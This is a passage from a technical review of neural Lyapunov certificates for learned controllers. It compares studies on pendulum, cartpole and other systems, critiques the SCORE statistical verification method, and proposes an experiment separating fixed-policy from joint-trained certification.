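For a few systems, the true region of attraction is known without simulation. One is the Van der Pol oscillator, an electrical circuit model with two state variables. When time runs backwards, its region of attraction is bounded by a known closed curve. The oscillator has no controller, but a fixed controller can be absorbed into a system's equations, which leaves a system of the same kind. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, trained a neural certificate for this oscillator and checked it with dReal. They plot a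 verified region that comes close to the true one and is larger than those of two quadratic functions, but they don't report what percentage of the true region it covers.

The method also covers the states near the goal. It adds a quadratic term to the network, chosen so that near the goal V̇ equals −α‖x‖², with α positive, plus terms that shrink faster. Bounds on those terms give a radius within which V̇ is certain to be negative, and dReal checks the states outside it. The argument requires twice-differentiable equations and a stable linearised system. A tanh policy could meet these requirements, but a ReLU policy with a kink at the goal would not.

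### The studies side by side

The table lists the main attempts on fixed controllers, followed by joint-training results for comparison.

| Study | Controller fixed? | Training of the controller | System | Evidence | Left out near the goal | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richards and colleagues | Yes | None (LQR formula) | Pendulum | Formal | Not reported | Most of the simulated region of attraction, no percentage |
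| Yin and colleagues | Yes | Policy gradient, no biases | Pendulum | Formal | Nothing | Ellipse within 42° of upright, area not reported |
| Schwan and colleagues | Yes | Imitation of MPC | Power converter | Formal | Nothing, but a linear controller takes over | Every state where the MPC has a solution |
| Chang and Gao | Yes | PPO | Pendulum | Sampled | Centre of the band | None found |
| Lechner and colleagues | Yes | PPO with a smoothness penalty | Pendulum with disturbances | Formal, with an unchecked assumption | Target set reaching 0.2 | Domain reaching 0.5, if trajectories stay in it |
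| Long and colleagues | Yes | PPO, SAC, TD-MPC | Pendulum | Sampled | Ball of radius 0.05 | No violation found in the full state space |
| Long and colleagues | Yes | SAC, TD-MPC | Cartpole | Sampled | Ball of radius 0.5 | No violation found in the full state space |
| Chang and colleagues | No | Joint, from LQR | Pendulum | Formal | Ball of radius 0.2 | Conditions hold up to distance 6 |
| Wu and colleagues | No | Joint, from LQR | Cartpole | Formal | Cube reaching 0.1 | Volume 0.021 |
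| Mandal and colleagues | No | Joint, from PPO | Docking | Formal | Goal of radius 0.5 m | Starting square reaching 11 m |
| Long and colleagues, M = 1 | No | Joint | Pendulum, path tracking, quadrotor | Formal | Not reported | 7%, 61% and 4% of the box |

The last column contains percentages, areas, distances and verbal descriptions, so it cannot be sorted by size. The omissions near the goal also differ in relative size. Lechner and colleagues' target set covers 16 per cent of their domain's area. The cube that Wu and colleagues exclude for the cartpole is about 8 per cent of the volume of the average certified region. The ball in Long and colleagues' pendulum test occupies less than 0.01 per cent of the state space.

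Even if every row of the table included coverage, the regions would not be directly comparable, because the rows differ in the system, the network, the training and the verifier all at once. Yin et al. and Lechner et al. had also trained their fixed controllers in ways that made a proof easier.

### A statistical bound in place of a verifier

The "Evidence" column leaves room for something between a proof and a sampled check. Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, estimate the largest value that V̇ takes anywhere in a region. If that value is negative, V falls everywhere. Whereas a sampled check bounds only the share of violating states, SCORE aims to rule out violations altogether, with a stated confidence, in five steps:

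1. Choose a sublevel set to test, and a smaller one inside it where a separate local analysis has already proved that V falls. Only the band between the two remains to be checked.
2. Start many random walks in the band. Each step moves uphill on V̇ and adds random noise.
3. Divide the final values of V̇ into blocks and keep the largest value of each block.
4. Fit an extreme-value distribution to these maxima. This is the family of distributions that the largest of many random values tends to follow. When its shape parameter ξ is negative, the distribution ends at μ − σ/ξ, where μ is its location and σ its scale. This endpoint estimates the largest V̇ in the band.
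5. Resample the block maxima to obtain an upper confidence bound on the endpoint. Accept the region if the bound is negative and the fitted distribution passes a goodness-of-fit test.

A formal verifier's proof depends only on the equations and the software being correct. SCORE's confidence level holds only if the random walks have run long enough to settle into their long-term distribution. If they all miss a narrow peak where V̇ is positive, the answer will be wrong, even though the fitted distribution may look perfect. Zanotta and colleagues acknowledge that finite runs cannot establish in general that the walks have settled, and call the result a conditional statistical certificate.

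The theory also requires V̇ to fall with the same power of the distance from its highest point in every direction. This is a strong assumption here because V̇ approaches zero at the goal, so its largest value often lies on the inner edge of the band. There it typically falls in proportion to the distance moving away from the goal, but in proportion to the square of the distance along the edge. The maxima would still follow a distribution with a finite endpoint, but ξ would differ from the value the theorem predicts.

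The confidence level applies to a single region chosen in advance, but Zanotta and colleagues repeat the test in a binary search to find the largest acceptable region. With ten tests at 99 per cent confidence, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance could be as high as 10 per cent.

On the Van der Pol oscillator, sum-of-squares programming certified 95 per cent of the true region. SCORE accepted 83 per cent with the same polynomial, so it rejected some regions that the exact method had proved sound. Zanotta and colleagues reached 37 per cent with a simpler candidate of their own. The statistical bound thus reduced coverage by 12 percentage points, and the change of candidate reduced it by a further 46.

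SCORE was also tested on a system with 500 state variables, within a ten-minute limit. The formal methods tested for comparison reached their limits at between 2 and 20 variables, but each used its own kind of candidate, so the difference may not be due to the verifier alone. The 500-variable system is linear, and the eigenvalues of its matrix, which a computer finds within seconds, already prove that it is stable from every starting state. The test therefore shows SCORE's speed on a problem with a known answer.

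Accuracy is harder to judge in so many dimensions. For an ordinary rounded peak, the theorem gives a shape parameter of ξ = −2/N, where N is the number of state variables. With N = 500, ξ is −0.004, which puts the endpoint 250 scale units above the location. A fitted value of −0.005 would put it only 200 units above. A small error in the fitted shape could therefore change whether the bound is negative.

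Zanotta and colleagues did not test a learned controller. Their method needs only the gradient of V̇, so one could apply it to a fixed policy whose network is too large for a verifier.

### An experiment that changes only one thing

None of the studies in the table isolates the effect of adjusting the controller. An experiment could isolate it by starting two searches from the same trained policy and allowing only one search to change the policy.

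The pendulum would need the least computation, and ideally it would be tested at motor ratios near 8 and at 0.4, because a result for a strong motor may not hold for a weak one. The experiment could use ten policies trained by standard PPO with different random seeds. With two layers of 20 neurons each, they would be small enough for current verifiers. If a policy has an offset at the goal, the experimenter should correct it before the two searches begin. Otherwise joint training would get credit for fixing an error that a single subtraction can remove.

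In one arm, the policy stays fixed and only the certificate is trained on counterexamples. In the other, the same counterexamples may also change the policy. Both arms use the same certificate network, initial parameters, box, excluded ball and computing time. The same verifier then checks every result with the same time limit.

For each policy, the experimenter would report whether the proof succeeded, the region of attraction as a share of the box, and the coverage. Suppose the fixed policy stabilises 50 per cent of the box and its certificate covers 40 per cent of that region, so 20 per cent of the box is certified. Suppose the adjusted policy stabilises 60 per cent with a coverage of 80 per cent, so 48 per cent is certified. Most of the gain would then come from the controller being easier to certify, and little from its recovering from more states. Comparing the reward before and after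 the adjustment would show how much reward was lost.

To help explain such a gain, the experimenter could freeze the adjusted policy, discard its certificate and train a new one from the original starting parameters. If the new certificate reached the same coverage, the adjustment would have made the policy itself easier to certify. If coverage fell back to 40 per cent, the gain would have come from how joint training finds certificates, and a better search might achieve the same coverage for the original policy.

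Ten pairs would be enough to detect a consistent effect, because chance alone would give the adjusted policy higher coverage in all ten only about once in a thousand experiments. Wu and colleagues' procedure for PPO policies could supply both policies in each pair if the fixed-policy search continued alongside the joint one and the verifier checked both results.
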